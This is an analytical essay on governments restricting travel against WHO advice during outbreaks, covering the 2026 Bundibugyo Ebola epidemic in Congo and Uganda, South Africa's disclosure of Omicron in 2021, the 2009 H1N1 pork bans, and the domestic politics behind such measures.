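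Tedros declared an international emergency on 17 May. According to Völkerrechtsblog, he was the first Director-General to do so before convening the Emergency Committee. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), Tedros thanked the Congolese and Ugandan governments for their "frankness" about the risk to others, which had given the rest of the world time to prepare. WHO advised that no country should close its borders or restrict travel or trade, arguing that such measures come from fear, damage local economies and drive people to unmonitored border crossings, where infected travellers are harder to find.

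The United States imposed its ban the next day. For 30 days it refused entry to foreigners who had been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan during the previous 21 days, although South Sudan had reported no cases. The ban initially exempted US permanent residents. On 20 May an Air France flight bound for Detroit had to divert to Canada because a Congolese passenger had boarded by mistake. US authorities then required any flight carrying people who had recently been in the three countries to land at Washington Dulles airport for screening. On 22 May they extended the ban to permanent residents, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CDC order under Title 42 imposes entry restrictions on certain noncitizens* (2026), a dated record of the US measures.

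WHO published its formal recommendations the same day in *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). It advised against suspending flights from Congo and Uganda or denying entry to people arriving from either country. WHO rated the risk as very high for Congo, high for Uganda and its region, and low for the rest of the world. It also asked every government to report any measure affecting international traffic. Uganda still had only two confirmed cases, and neither patient was known to have infected anyone else there.

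Other governments followed the US example. Canada announced a 90-day ban on residents of the three countries, and the Bahamas, Jordan and Bahrain suspended entry for 30 days, according to *Countries Expand Travel Restrictions Amid Rising Ebola Threat* (2026). Rwanda had already closed its border with eastern Congo, as Newswav's *WHO* reported in the first week of the emergency. On 28 May Jean Kaseya, head of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, said 15 countries had some form of travel restriction. *Africa CDC Chief Condemns Ebola Travel Restrictions and Broken Aid Promises* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Kaseya called the restrictions unacceptable and predicted they would harm the affected countries' economies.

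The timing mattered because the men's football World Cup was due to start on 11 June in the United States, Canada and Mexico. Canada linked its 90-day measure to the tournament. Before it began, the US government also pressed European governments over travel from the region. Many travellers from Central and East Africa change planes in Europe, so the US ban depended partly on checks at European airports, as the diverted Air France flight had shown. Extra precautions before an event that draws huge crowds can be reasonable, but the tournament did not make infected travellers more contagious before symptoms appeared, and the US ban continued after the tournament ended on 19 July.

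The affected countries also received aid. The European Union gave €15 million in humanitarian funding and flew in 100 tonnes of supplies, and Germany pledged about €160 million in development aid to Congo and Uganda for 2026 and 2027. According to Völkerrechtsblog, this fell well short of what the response needed, especially since the United States, the largest of the countries that imposed restrictions, had cancelled about 80% of its development agency's global health awards.

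### The US government's reasons

CDC explained its reasons in a series of public orders, most fully in *Continuing the Suspension of the Right to Introduce Certain Persons* (2026), the renewal of 12 August. Its first argument is the size of the epidemic. Between 13 July and 9 August, confirmed cases in Congo rose from 1,873 to 4,318, and recent assessments suggested the true number could be two to four times higher than reported. Health workers were tracing about 78% of patients' contacts, below the 95% CDC considers necessary to slow the spread.

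The epidemic has grown a great deal since. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in Congo by 17 November. A week later the totals had passed 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Governments had good reason to worry about travellers from Ituri in the autumn of 2026.

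CDC's second argument is that this virus has no widely approved vaccine or antiviral drug. That makes each case more dangerous, but it does not explain why the United States needed a ban in 2026 when it had managed without one in 2014, when there was also no approved vaccine against any form of Ebola.

The third argument is that an infected person can feel well for up to 21 days, and airport temperature checks will not find someone who has no fever. The order cites a doctor who caught the virus while treating patients in Congo, travelled while he or she still felt well, and was diagnosed only after arriving in France. Officials then had to trace and monitor people who might have been exposed, including US citizens. But the order states that infected people do not spread the virus until symptoms begin. Someone who arrives without symptoms therefore endangers others only if they later fall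 ill and nobody isolates them in time. This is a good reason to follow up every arrival for 21 days, but a weaker reason to refuse entry.

CDC's best answer is that admitting fewer people from the region would let the United States concentrate its staff, screening, laboratories and quarantine facilities on returning citizens, whom it could not refuse in the same way. According to the order, the ban had reduced the strain on the system and improved the monitoring of those who did arrive. This matters under Article 43, which asks whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. CDC does not give the number of travellers involved or the number its staff could have handled, so the claim is difficult to judge.

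The US order applies to foreigners of any nationality who have recently been in one of the three countries, so a Ugandan living in London could still travel to New York. Völkerrechtsblog inaccurately describes it as a nationality-based ban, though nationality did matter because US citizens were exempt. The government later narrowed that exemption. From July it stopped some citizens leaving Congo from boarding flights home, and by 12 August anyone who had been in Congo, including US citizens, had to spend 21 days elsewhere before taking a commercial flight to the United States.

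Seven American aid workers spent their quarantine at a US facility in Kenya. A Kenyan court had earlier suspended the plan for the facility, which Americans were to build and staff with no role for Kenyan health authorities.

The US still treated people coming from Uganda unequally. Citizens could fly home through designated airports and be screened, while a permanent resident who had been on the same flight and in the same city had to wait abroad for three weeks. If screening and follow-up were adequate for citizens, the medical case for excluding permanent residents was weak, and CDC would have to rely on its argument about limited staff.

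### Uganda after its last case

Uganda's outbreak stayed small. By 13 June it had 19 confirmed cases and two deaths, and almost all the patients were Congolese who had crossed the border, according to AFP's *Uganda slams 'unfair' Ebola air travel restrictions* (2026). The twentieth and last confirmed case came on 21 June. Fifteen of the 20 patients had caught the virus in Congo, and the other five infections were linked to those cases. The last patient left hospital on 16 July, and all 836 identified contacts completed monitoring.

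Reports give different end dates for the outbreak because they refer to different events. Uganda declared it over on 28 July. *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), from ESCMID, the European society for infectious disease specialists, describes this as an announcement that local transmission had stopped. WHO normally waits until 42 days after the last patient has tested negative twice. WHO and Africa CDC recognised the end of the outbreak on 27 August, 42 days after the last patient was discharged. At about the same time, the Emergency Committee commended Uganda for controlling the disease quickly.

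African health officials had already asked the United States to lift its restrictions. In July Kaseya wrote to the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., allAfrica reported. His agency argued that countries that detect outbreaks early and report them openly deserve recognition, and that screening travellers and monitoring people who might have been exposed would protect the United States. It wanted Washington to assess Uganda separately from Congo, according to Xinhua's *Africa CDC urges U.S. to remove Ebola-related entry restriction on Uganda* (2026).

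CDC's August order assesses Uganda separately and acknowledges that it had contained its outbreak and found no further transmission. The order still keeps Uganda under the same ban because people continued to cross from Congo by land, some of them to seek medical care in western Uganda. Yet CDC's travel advice for Uganda was only that Americans take enhanced precautions, the second of its four warning levels, while it told them to avoid Ituri and North Kivu.

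The United States renewed the ban in September and again on 11 October, according to CDC's *Order* (2026). By then, WHO and Africa CDC had both called for Uganda to be removed from the ban, according to Daily Monitor's *Ebola* (2026). The United States renewed it for another 30 days on 10 November. When that order expires, the ban will have covered Uganda for almost seven months, with no new confirmed cases there after the first five weeks.

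Two cases in October gave CDC's argument some support. A traveller who had been in Congo passed through Uganda and tested positive on reaching Kenya. Later that month a second traveller, whom officials suspected of having been in Congo, also passed through Uganda and tested positive in Nigeria. Neither case meant that Ebola was spreading in Uganda, and a ban limited to people who had been in Congo would in principle have covered both. But travellers can conceal a visit to Congo, or their tickets may not show it, and a ban on everyone coming from Uganda would also cover them. This is the strongest reason for keeping Uganda on the list, though it has to be weighed against excluding everyone else who had been in a country of some 50 million people.

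The United States did not choose which countries to restrict simply by whether they had reported Ebola. Kenya and Nigeria reported Ebola in October, but the US order of 10 November covered neither. South Sudan was on the US list from the start without having reported a case, while Rwanda, which borders the affected province of North Kivu, was never on it.

South Sudan's treatment also makes it doubtful that Uganda could have escaped the US ban by keeping quiet about the two patients in Kampala. Uganda shares a long border with the affected part of Congo, and CDC was willing to restrict a neighbour because of the risk alone. The US ban on Uganda was therefore perhaps only partly a penalty for disclosure, in the strict sense of a loss that silence might have avoided. But a health minister in another country would notice that fast reporting and successful containment did not get Uganda off the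 list any sooner than South Sudan.

### The Gulf states

Two Gulf states kept restrictions on Uganda well after its outbreak ended. These may have mattered more to ordinary Ugandans than the US ban, because the Gulf is a major destination for migrant workers and a hub for onward flights. The United Arab Emirates introduced its measures against Ugandan nationals in June and first announced it was easing them on 26 September (Etukuri, 2026, *UAE eases Ebola-related entry measures for Uganda*).

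In November the UAE allowed in Ugandans who had been out of their country for at least 21 days, along with students who had enrolled before June. This suggests that it had previously turned away even Ugandans who had been abroad for longer than the incubation period. If so, the earlier restriction was based on nationality rather than risk of infection, and it would be very hard to defend under Article 43. Ugandan officials disagreed about how far the easing went. Xinhua's *UAE eases Ebola-related travel restrictions on Ugandans* (2026) reports that the foreign minister described the remaining conditions, while a senior health official cited assurances that the UAE had already lifted all restrictions.

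Qatar had barred passengers who arrived from Uganda or travelled through it. Qatar dropped this rule on 23 November, according to *Qatar eases Ebola-related travel restrictions on Uganda* (2026) in the Ugandan newspaper The Observer. That was 88 days after WHO recognised the end of Uganda's outbreak. Ugandans could again change planes in Doha, and those recruited by licensed agencies could take up jobs in Qatar.

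### Uganda's own border, and Kenya

Uganda protested that blanket restrictions were unfair but imposed a severe restriction of its own on Congo. At the end of October, its border with Congo was still closed except to cargo and humanitarian workers (Thome, 2026, *US Embassy Kampala issues new health alert*). After the cases in Kenya and Nigeria, Uganda also barred people who had been in Congo from transiting through the country.

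Uganda had better reasons than most countries for its restrictions. Three-quarters of its patients had caught the virus in Congo, and sick people were crossing the border to find treatment. Its exceptions also kept goods and aid moving. But WHO's advice of 17 May against closing borders made no exception for neighbours, and WHO had warned that people would turn to unofficial crossings. In October Uganda's health ministry threatened to prosecute anyone who entered by an unauthorised route and asked local people to report suspected crossings, according to Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting to curb Ebola* (2026). The ministry evidently thought that some people were using unofficial crossings, as WHO had predicted.

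With the closure, Uganda treated Congo much as the United States was treating Uganda. This weakened Uganda's protest, but less than it might seem. Uganda complained that other governments ignored the difference between a country with 20 cases, all of them traced, and one with thousands, and Congo could not make the same complaint.

Kenya is a clearer example of a country that lost something by reporting. It does not border Congo, and Saudi Arabia restricted travel from Kenya after it reported Ebola brought in by a traveller from abroad. By 17 November, neither Kenya nor Nigeria had reported a new case since WHO's previous bulletin on 6 November, and both had begun the 42-day countdown to the end of their outbreaks. Without a report, Saudi Arabia would have had little reason to single out Kenya, so the restriction looks much more like a penalty for disclosure than the US ban on Uganda does.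 Concealment would still have been risky, since health workers and the traveller's contacts would have known.

In 2014, Kenya had itself been among the 43 states that refused entry to foreigners from the Ebola-affected countries, according to Rhymer and Speare. Rwanda and South Sudan also refused entry. Bahrain, Canada and Qatar did too, and they restricted travel again in 2026.

### Were states more restrained in 2026?

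The two counts, 58 states in 2015 and 15 in 2026, do not show that governments had become more restrained. Rhymer and Speare searched systematically for the rules of every State Party, months into the epidemic. Kaseya gave a total at a press briefing eleven days after the emergency began, before the UAE had acted and before the epidemic reached Kenya or Nigeria. By mid-July there were enough measures that Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) listed them by country and airline. A fair comparison would require searching the rules of all 196 states several times during the epidemic.

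There is also little sign that the 2024 amendments changed how states behaved. Their main addition to Article 43 was a way to request consultations through the Director-General. Uganda may have used this procedure without it being publicly known, because the consultations are confidential, but its known efforts took other forms. It protested in public and briefed the UAE's authorities directly, and Africa CDC wrote to Washington in its support. The UAE and Qatar eventually relented, but the United States did not.

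The reasons that states give WHO are also secret. Article 43 required governments that refused entry to explain their reasons to WHO within 48 hours, and the recommendations of 22 May asked them again to report their measures. The US orders are public, but they justify the ban under American law, not under the Regulations. A press list of restrictions does not show whether Jordan or the Bahamas sent WHO any evidence.

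WHO's advice became somewhat more cautious as the epidemic grew. In May, WHO saw no need for airports outside the region to screen arriving passengers. On 25 November, Tedros recommended that other countries identify and assess travellers who might have been exposed to the virus, while avoiding unnecessary interference with flights. Governments that had screened arrivals from the beginning could fairly say that WHO had come round to their view, but WHO still favoured targeted checks over the entry bans that other governments had imposed.

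The cost to the reporting countries is the least documented aspect of these episodes. Uganda's government spokesperson, Alan Kasujja, described disrupted journeys for work, study, business and tourism in Xinhua's *Qatar lifts Ebola-related travel restrictions on Ugandans* (2026), but did not estimate what they cost. An estimate would have to include the wages recruits lost while waiting to start jobs in the Gulf, as well as losses from empty hotel rooms and cancelled business trips. It would also have to separate losses caused by government restrictions from those caused by tourists' own fear, as with Peru's losses in 1991.

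## What happened to South Africa after it disclosed Omicron?

On 24 November 2021 South Africa told WHO that its scientists had found a new variant of the COVID-19 virus. WHO named it Omicron two days later. By then Britain had stopped flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours, and the United States and the European Union soon restricted travel from the region too. The bans came too late to keep Omicron out of Europe or North America, though they may have delayed its spread by a few days. South Africa continued to report new variants.

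### From the first samples to the first bans

In early November South Africa was between waves of COVID-19, with only 100 to 200 new cases a day. Then cases began to rise around Pretoria, at first in universities and colleges. *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa* (Viana, Moyo and colleagues, 2022) describes how laboratories found the cause. A widely used test looks for several of the virus's genes, and a growing number of positive samples failed to show one of them. The Alpha variant had produced the same pattern, but it was rare in South Africa, so scientists prioritized these samples for genetic sequencing.

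On 19 November, results from eight samples collected between 14 and 16 November showed a new lineage with an unusual number of mutations. Scientists then found it in 29 of 32 routine samples from across Gauteng, the province that includes Pretoria and Johannesburg. Over the next four days they confirmed it in two more provinces.

Meanwhile, a laboratory in Botswana independently found the same variant by sequencing four samples taken on 11 November, which officials linked to foreign visitors on a diplomatic mission. The scientists told Botswana's health ministry on 22 November and uploaded the sequences the next day to GISAID, an international database of virus genomes. Hong Kong found the variant at almost the same time in a traveller from South Africa. Accounts differ on who published first. Sajid Javid, the British health secretary, told Parliament on 26 November that the first sequence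 came from Hong Kong (*Oral Statement on B.1.1.529 variant*). Either way, South Africa probably could not have kept the variant secret for more than a few days.

South Africa reported the variant to WHO on 24 November and held a press conference the next day. On 26 November WHO classed it as a "variant of concern", its most serious category. According to Quartz, WHO had never upgraded a variant so quickly. Scientists had first detected the Delta variant in India in October 2020, but WHO did not give it that label until May 2021, when it was already causing a catastrophic wave there.

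On the evening of South Africa's press conference, before WHO had classified the variant, Britain announced restrictions on six countries: South Africa, Botswana, Lesotho, Eswatini, Namibia and Zimbabwe (UK government, *6 African countries added to red list to protect public health*). It banned passenger flights from noon on 26 November until early on 28 November, when quarantine hotels would be ready. After that, British and Irish residents returning from the six countries had to pay for ten days in a quarantine hotel. Britain refused entry to everyone else who had been in those countries in the previous ten days.

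The United States announced its ban on 26 November in a presidential proclamation, *Suspension of Entry as Immigrants and Nonimmigrants of Certain Additional Persons* (2021), published in the Federal Register. From 29 November it refused entry to most foreigners who had been in any of eight countries during the previous 14 days. These were the six that Britain had restricted, plus Malawi and Mozambique. By the end of the month more than fifty countries had introduced new travel restrictions. A few applied them to the whole world. Israel, for example, barred all foreigners.

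### African neighbours and European exceptions

When Britain announced its first restrictions, laboratories had uploaded Omicron sequences only from South Africa, Botswana and Hong Kong. Britain restricted four African countries with no uploaded Omicron sequences but did not restrict Hong Kong.

The US government said it had included South Africa's neighbours in the ban because people travelled constantly across the region's borders, some of those countries had detected cases, and the region did little genetic sequencing. The last reason makes medical sense, because a country that sequences few samples can easily miss a new variant. But it meant that South Africa's neighbours would not have been protected by staying silent after South Africa found Omicron, since some of them were banned partly for having limited means of looking for it.

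A later CDC report, *SARS-CoV-2 B.1.1.529 (Omicron) Variant*, gives different criteria for the choice of countries: case counts, the extent of local spread and the number of travellers arriving in the United States from countries with cases. Those criteria explain the ban on South Africa better than the bans on neighbours that had found no cases.

On 27 November Britain added Angola, Malawi, Mozambique and Zambia to its red list. Two days later Javid told Parliament that the countries with confirmed cases included Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Portugal, according to the UK government's *Oral statement to update on the Omicron variant*. Britain had 11 cases. It put none of the European countries on the red list, but it required travellers from all countries to take a test within two days of arriving and to isolate until they had a negative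 result.

Britain added Nigeria to its red list on 6 December. Javid said in *Oral statement on the COVID-19 pandemic* that officials had linked at least 21 cases in England to travel from Nigeria. By then 52 countries had reported Omicron, and all 11 countries on the red list were in Africa.

There was a good medical reason to treat South Africa differently from Portugal. In Gauteng the share of COVID-19 tests that were positive rose from under 1% in the first week of November to 16% three weeks later and 35% a week after that. On 26 November two flights from South Africa landed in the Netherlands with about 624 passengers. Sixty-one tested positive, and at least 13 of those had Omicron. A traveller from Johannesburg was much more likely to be infected than one from Lisbon. The same argument supports restricting travel from Botswana, where cases were doubling every two or three days. It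 is weaker for countries that Britain or the United States listed mainly because they were near South Africa or had close links with it, since many European countries had such links too.

The US and Britain also had different rules for their own residents. The US ban exempted citizens, permanent residents, many of their close relatives, diplomats, and air and ship crews. They could fly home with a negative test, although a test can miss a recent infection. Britain's hotel quarantine reduced the risk from returning residents more, because it kept them apart from other people until most infections would have been detected.

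### "Akin to punishing South Africa"

On 27 November, South Africa's foreign ministry (DIRCO) called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing" in *South Africa’s response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (2021). It also complained that countries had reacted very differently to cases elsewhere, which it said had no recent links with southern Africa. If the ministry meant Omicron cases, its claim about links was overstated, because an infected traveller in Hong Kong had come from South Africa.

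The ministry did not accuse anyone of breaking the International Health Regulations. The foreign minister, Naledi Pandor, said South Africa respected other countries' right to take necessary precautions but was worried about the damage to families, tourism and business. Her government tried to persuade each country separately to reconsider.

Meanwhile, South Africa received plenty of praise. When the British government announced that it was grounding flights from South Africa, it also thanked the country for its transparency. On 29 November the health ministers of the G7, a group of rich democracies, unanimously commended South Africa's openness, although some of their governments had just restricted travel from the country.

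### What the bans cost

The restrictions began just before southern Africa's busiest tourist season. In The Economist's *The Omicron variant and travel bans are hurting southern Africa* (2021), the owner of a cycle-tour company in Cape Town described an inbox full of cancellations. A booking agent for a dozen small safari camps had received only one cancellation, but many clients were hesitant. Some customers were also nervous about visiting Kenya and Uganda, which did not yet face restrictions, so fear of the virus, or of being stranded by the next ban, probably caused some of the lost business.

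These accounts come from individual businesses and do not show the total loss. The larger figures in the same article mostly describe 2020, when foreign visits to South Africa fell by 71% and about 300,000 people lost their jobs, so the Omicron bans did not cause those losses. The bans hit an industry that had already lost most of its foreign customers. They may therefore have cost it less money than they would have in a normal year, although many firms were less able to survive the loss.

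Tourism made up about 3% of the economy in South Africa, 11% in Namibia and 13% in Botswana, which gives a rough idea of what the travel bans put at risk. If all tourism had stopped for one average month, South Africa would have lost about 0.25% of a year's output, Namibia 0.9% and Botswana 1.1%. These figures may be too high, because residents could still take holidays at home and some foreigners could still come, or too low, because December is busier than an average month. Relative to the size of its economy, Namibia had almost four times as much to lose as South Africa, though it was not among the first places to report Omicron.

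Researchers could measure the actual loss by comparing arrivals from countries that imposed bans with arrivals from countries that did not, before and after 26 November. They would also need to allow for tourists who stayed away because of South Africa's wave of infections, which exceeded 22,000 cases a day by 9 December.

The bans may also have slowed research on Omicron. The Economist reported that they might be delaying deliveries of reagents, the chemicals laboratories need to study the virus, but it did not say how large any shortage was. Britain's flight ban exempted cargo planes without passengers. That would not have fully protected supplies, because passenger planes also carry a lot of freight.

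### Did the restrictions buy time?

Britain and the United States expected their travel restrictions only to delay Omicron. Javid told Parliament that the aim was to "buy ourselves time" while scientists studied the variant and more people received boosters. The United States gave a similar reason for its ban when lifting it, in *Revoking Proclamation 10315* (Federal Register, 2022).

This was a serious argument on 26 November. Omicron had more than 30 mutations in the spike protein, the part of the virus that most vaccines train the body to recognise. Early signs suggested it might spread faster than Delta and partly evade vaccines, and nobody knew how severe an illness it caused. Many governments had also been criticised for acting too slowly in early 2020. On 29 November Britain offered boosters to all adults and cut the minimum wait after a second dose from six months to three.

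How long a travel ban delays an epidemic depends on how fast the virus spreads and what share of infected arrivals the ban stops. Viana and colleagues estimated from virus genomes that Omicron was doubling about every 2.8 days in Gauteng. If it grew as quickly in Britain, restrictions that halved the number of infected people who started the British epidemic would delay it by one doubling, or about three days. To delay it by nine days, restrictions would have to stop nine out of ten of those people. That total includes people who landed before the ban and people who came through countries that were not on the list.

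Britain gave about three million boosters in the week to 5 December, or roughly 400,000 a day. Delaying the epidemic by three days would have allowed more than a million extra boosters before infections reached any given level, and a nine-day delay would have allowed between three and four million. Even a short delay could protect many people. But Britain probably did not stop nine-tenths of the infections that started its epidemic, because Omicron had already been spreading abroad for some time.

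According to Viana and colleagues, the common ancestor of the Omicron viruses they studied in southern Africa probably existed around 9 October, more than six weeks before South Africa's report. They could not tell where the variant had first appeared.

The best-documented early cases in Europe are linked to a women's water polo tournament in Brno, in the Czech Republic, from 12 to 14 November. Rudin, Bollen and colleagues (2023), in *Investigation of an international water polo tournament in Czechia*, traced infections among Belgian, Swiss and German players and people they had met after returning home. The investigators first suspected the South African team, but all its members had tested negative before, during and after the tournament, and the viruses from the European players did not closely match those sequenced in South Africa.

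The contact tracing shows that Omicron had reached Europe by 14 November, ten days before South Africa's report. Rudin and colleagues also conclude that it had been circulating there for several weeks before the report, but this is less certain. They base it on genetic estimates that the infections linked to the tournament had common ancestors around 3 or 4 November. Those estimates don't show where the ancestors were. The ancestors could have infected people outside Europe, in countries that did little sequencing, and their descendants could have reached Brno separately.

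Other traces of Omicron predate South Africa's report. *Real-Time Monitoring of SARS-CoV-2 Variants in Oklahoma Wastewater through Allele-Specific RT-qPCR* describes signs of the variant in Oklahoma's sewage on 11 and 19 November. It also cites a patient sample from the Netherlands dated 19 November and sewage from New York dated 21 November.

But an early arrival does not always start an epidemic. *Genome Sequencing of Wastewater Confirms the Arrival of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Variant* (Agrawal, Orschler and colleagues, 2022) reports that Omicron's mutations were detected in sewage from Frankfurt Airport before doctors confirmed the first case in an arriving passenger on 26 November. However, it found only limited spread in the city in November. Keeping out further infected travellers could still have slowed the epidemic in a place like Frankfurt.

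The case for the bans weakened quickly. On 6 December Javid reported 336 cases in Britain and said that people were very probably catching Omicron from one another in several regions of England. Britain emptied its red list on 15 December. The UK government's *11 countries removed from the UK’s red list* (2021) says that the list had bought time by delaying Omicron but was no longer proportionate. It does not say how many days the list had gained.

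The United States kept its travel ban until 31 December, when Omicron had spread to more than 100 countries and was common among Americans. The EU kept its restrictions until January. Those extra weeks probably achieved little, since by then most new infections were coming from people who had not been to southern Africa.

WHO's Emergency Committee reviewed the evidence on 19 January 2022. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *IHR Emergency Committee* (2022) reproduces parts of its statement, in which WHO advised countries to lift or ease travel bans because they added no value and caused economic and social stress. WHO said the failure of the Omicron restrictions to limit international spread showed that such measures were ineffective "over time". Omicron's rapid spread to 87 countries by 16 December supports that judgment. But the British and US governments had mainly claimed to be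 delaying the virus, and a ban can do that for a few days without limiting how far the virus eventually spreads. The evidence fits a short initial delay, followed by weeks in which the bans harmed southern Africa for little or no benefit.

### Did South Africa stop reporting?

The same committee praised South Africa for sharing information quickly. It also warned that blanket bans might "discourage transparent and rapid reporting" of new variants, according to *Blanket Travel Restrictions Don’t Work*, a statement from the United Nations tourism agency (UNWTO). South Africa's own behaviour shows no sign that the bans discouraged it from reporting.

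In December 2020, South African scientists identified the Beta variant, and other countries responded with travel restrictions that took months to lift. Eleven months later, South Africa reported Omicron within days of finding it. Richard Lessells, a doctor on the team that identified Omicron, told Green that the scientists had expected new travel bans but thought it more important to give other countries a head start (*Will whoever identifies the next COVID-19 variant be punished for it?*, 2022).

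South Africa kept reporting after Omicron as well. In April 2022 its scientists announced two more Omicron subvariants, BA.4 and BA.5, which later caused new waves of infection around the world. In early 2024 they reported another unusual variant, BA.2.87.1. These reports are a weaker test of deterrence than the one in November 2021, because Omicron was already everywhere and governments were dropping travel bans. But no deterrent effect on South Africa can be shown, and its conduct after Beta is fairly strong evidence against one.

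South Africa may not be typical. It had a network of skilled laboratories whose staff saw open sharing as part of their job, and tourism made up a fairly small part of its economy. Lessells worried that scientists in other countries might be more reluctant to share after seeing how the world had treated South Africa. Victoria Fan, a health policy researcher at the University of Hawaii, argued that African countries should use their data to bargain for better treatment, since they had little other leverage. Fan was as concerned about vaccines as about travel. *The End of the Beginning?*, an article about pandemic research, cites a complaint by Keymanthri Moodley and colleagues that southern African scientists shared the data that helped companies update their vaccines for Omicron, but patients in the region were often the last to receive them.

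Instead of hiding a variant it had found, a government that wanted to avoid another ban could spend less on sequencing and leave other countries to find the next variant. South Africa did not do this either, but in a country with fewer laboratories, such a decision would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary budget cut.

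## Why do governments restrict travel against WHO's advice, and does it work?

Governments that restrict travel against WHO's advice often do so to protect themselves from blame at home, and foreigners bear much of the harm. Some also protect their citizens' health. Restrictions aimed at one affected country usually delay a fast-spreading disease by days or weeks and seldom keep it out. But a few places that controlled nearly all arrivals avoided widespread COVID-19 until 2021 or 2022.

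### Who takes the blame and who pays

Suppose a health minister follows WHO's advice and keeps the airports open. If an infected passenger lands and starts an outbreak, voters can see what the minister might have done to prevent it. If the minister suspends flights and no cases appear, nobody can prove that the suspension was unnecessary.

Ministers have good reason to fear this blame. South Korea's president, Park Geun-hye, lost public approval in 2015 over the response to Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), according to Worsnop's *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (2016). Voters also tend to overestimate how well border measures work. In October 2014, around 70% of Americans wanted tighter border measures against Ebola, although WHO had advised against a general travel ban.

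Foreign travellers and exporters cannot vote in the country that shuts them out. That country's own airlines, hotels and importers also lose money and may lobby against the restriction. Restrictions may also lead other governments to hide their outbreaks, but that harm comes years later, and voters are unlikely to trace it to one minister's decision.

The minister also has to decide early, when the evidence is weakest. At that stage, WHO's advice draws on earlier outbreaks, which may be a poor guide to the new one.

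Health officials do not always make the decision. On 3 February 2020, Seif Al-Abri, head of disease surveillance at Oman's health ministry, told a civil aviation committee that WHO advised against travel restrictions. Half an hour after leaving the meeting, Al-Abri learned that Oman would suspend flights to and from China (Eaton and Humphreys, 2020, *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response*).

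Canada defied WHO's advice on Ebola in 2014 but at first followed it on COVID-19. The country's chief public health officer said that other states would call Canada to account if it did anything different. But some provincial premiers argued that the federal government's delay was helping the virus spread, and individual provinces introduced their own restrictions, according to *Canada's response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*.

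Governments also copy one another. Once neighbouring countries have closed their borders, a minister who keeps their own country's borders open has to explain why. *Travel restrictions and infectious disease outbreaks* (Moon, Vaidya and colleagues, 2020) reviewed how the West African Ebola epidemic disrupted travel and found that peer pressure influenced both governments and travel companies, and that the companies' own decisions contributed significantly to the disruption.

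### The pork bans of 2009

In late April 2009 WHO declared an international emergency over a new H1N1 influenza virus and advised against restricting travel or trade. People called the disease swine flu, which encouraged the mistaken belief that pork could spread it. Worsnop found that 47 of WHO's 193 members imposed restrictions anyway, and 42 of them banned imports of live pigs, pork or other meat from some or all affected countries. WHO's survey of governments had missed most of these bans.

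A few governments restricted travel. China suspended flights to Mexico, and Singapore limited visas for Mexicans. Some countries quarantined North Americans whether or not they might have been exposed to an infected person. According to *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*, one of these countries defended its quarantine by complaining that the United States and Mexico were not screening travellers. WHO had not recommended such screening.

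Jordan's pork ban was largely for show. The country imported almost no American pork, and what it did import was frozen or heat-treated. In May 2009 the government banned only fresh pork and publicised the ban in the Jordanian press. An official at the agriculture ministry called the ban a precaution taken because of "public pressure and fear".

To find out why only some countries imposed barriers, Worsnop compared all 193 members, mainly on the strength of their democratic institutions (scored from −10 to 10) and on whether their laboratories could already diagnose influenza A. Worsnop used this laboratory capacity, which 86 countries had, as a rough indicator of how well a country could handle an outbreak. The analysis also accounted for wealth, trade, air links, pork imports and dependence on the United States.

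Among countries scoring 7 for democracy, those with weak laboratories were 28 percentage points more likely to impose barriers than those with strong ones. In the model, El Salvador had a 38% chance of imposing them, while Colombia, which was equally democratic but better prepared, had a 10% chance. Democracies with weak laboratories also imposed barriers sooner. In countries scoring below 4, laboratory capacity made no clear difference.

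Worsnop concludes that governments use restrictions as "political cover". A government that depends on voters and doubts that its hospitals can cope wants to show later that it did something. Colombia's government considered a pork ban but dropped it after the pork industry there objected. This suggests that governments are more careful about restrictions that would cost their own businesses money.

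A country that cannot test for a virus also has a stronger medical reason to keep it out, which could explain part of the pattern. But that reason would apply equally to dictatorships, and Worsnop found the effect only in the more democratic countries. Banning pork also had no clear medical motive, because pork did not spread the virus.

The explanation fits later emergencies less well. In 2014, neither democracy nor health spending predicted which countries would restrict travel in the two weeks after WHO declared an emergency over Ebola. Rich countries with strong health systems have also imposed entry bans, including Australia and Canada in 2014 and the United States in 2026. A weak health system cannot have been their reason, though they may still have wanted to avoid blame.

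Fear of retaliation did not prevent the pork bans either. Most of them targeted the United States, and countries that depended heavily on American trade were no less likely to impose them. The US government warned some countries to lift their bans but seems to have done little more. A poor country with an outbreak has little chance of deterring restrictions on its exports if the United States could not.

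### WHO's alarm and the closures of 2020

WHO's own declarations may prompt governments to restrict travel against its advice. Worsnop recorded the date each of 44 states first imposed barriers during the 2014 Ebola epidemic. The aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières had warned in March that the epidemic was unprecedented, but only Gambia and Bahrain imposed barriers before WHO declared an emergency on 8 August. Almost half of the 44 states imposed them in the next two weeks. Daily case and death counts did not help predict when countries would act, even though the epidemic grew much worse that autumn.

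Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues (2022), in *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision*, found a similar pattern with COVID-19. They started with a WHO database of border measures, checked each entry against official statements or news reports, and identified each state's first measure that went beyond WHO's advice. They counted quarantines, entry and visa restrictions, flight suspensions and border closures, but not travel warnings or health screening. They left the Schengen countries out of the timing analysis because those countries acted together.

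Only 27 states, or 14%, had imposed such measures before WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020. Almost half had done so by 7 February, and every state had by the end of March. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* gives a lower count, 96 countries by 3 April, but Worsnop and colleagues' figure is more convincing because they checked individual states.

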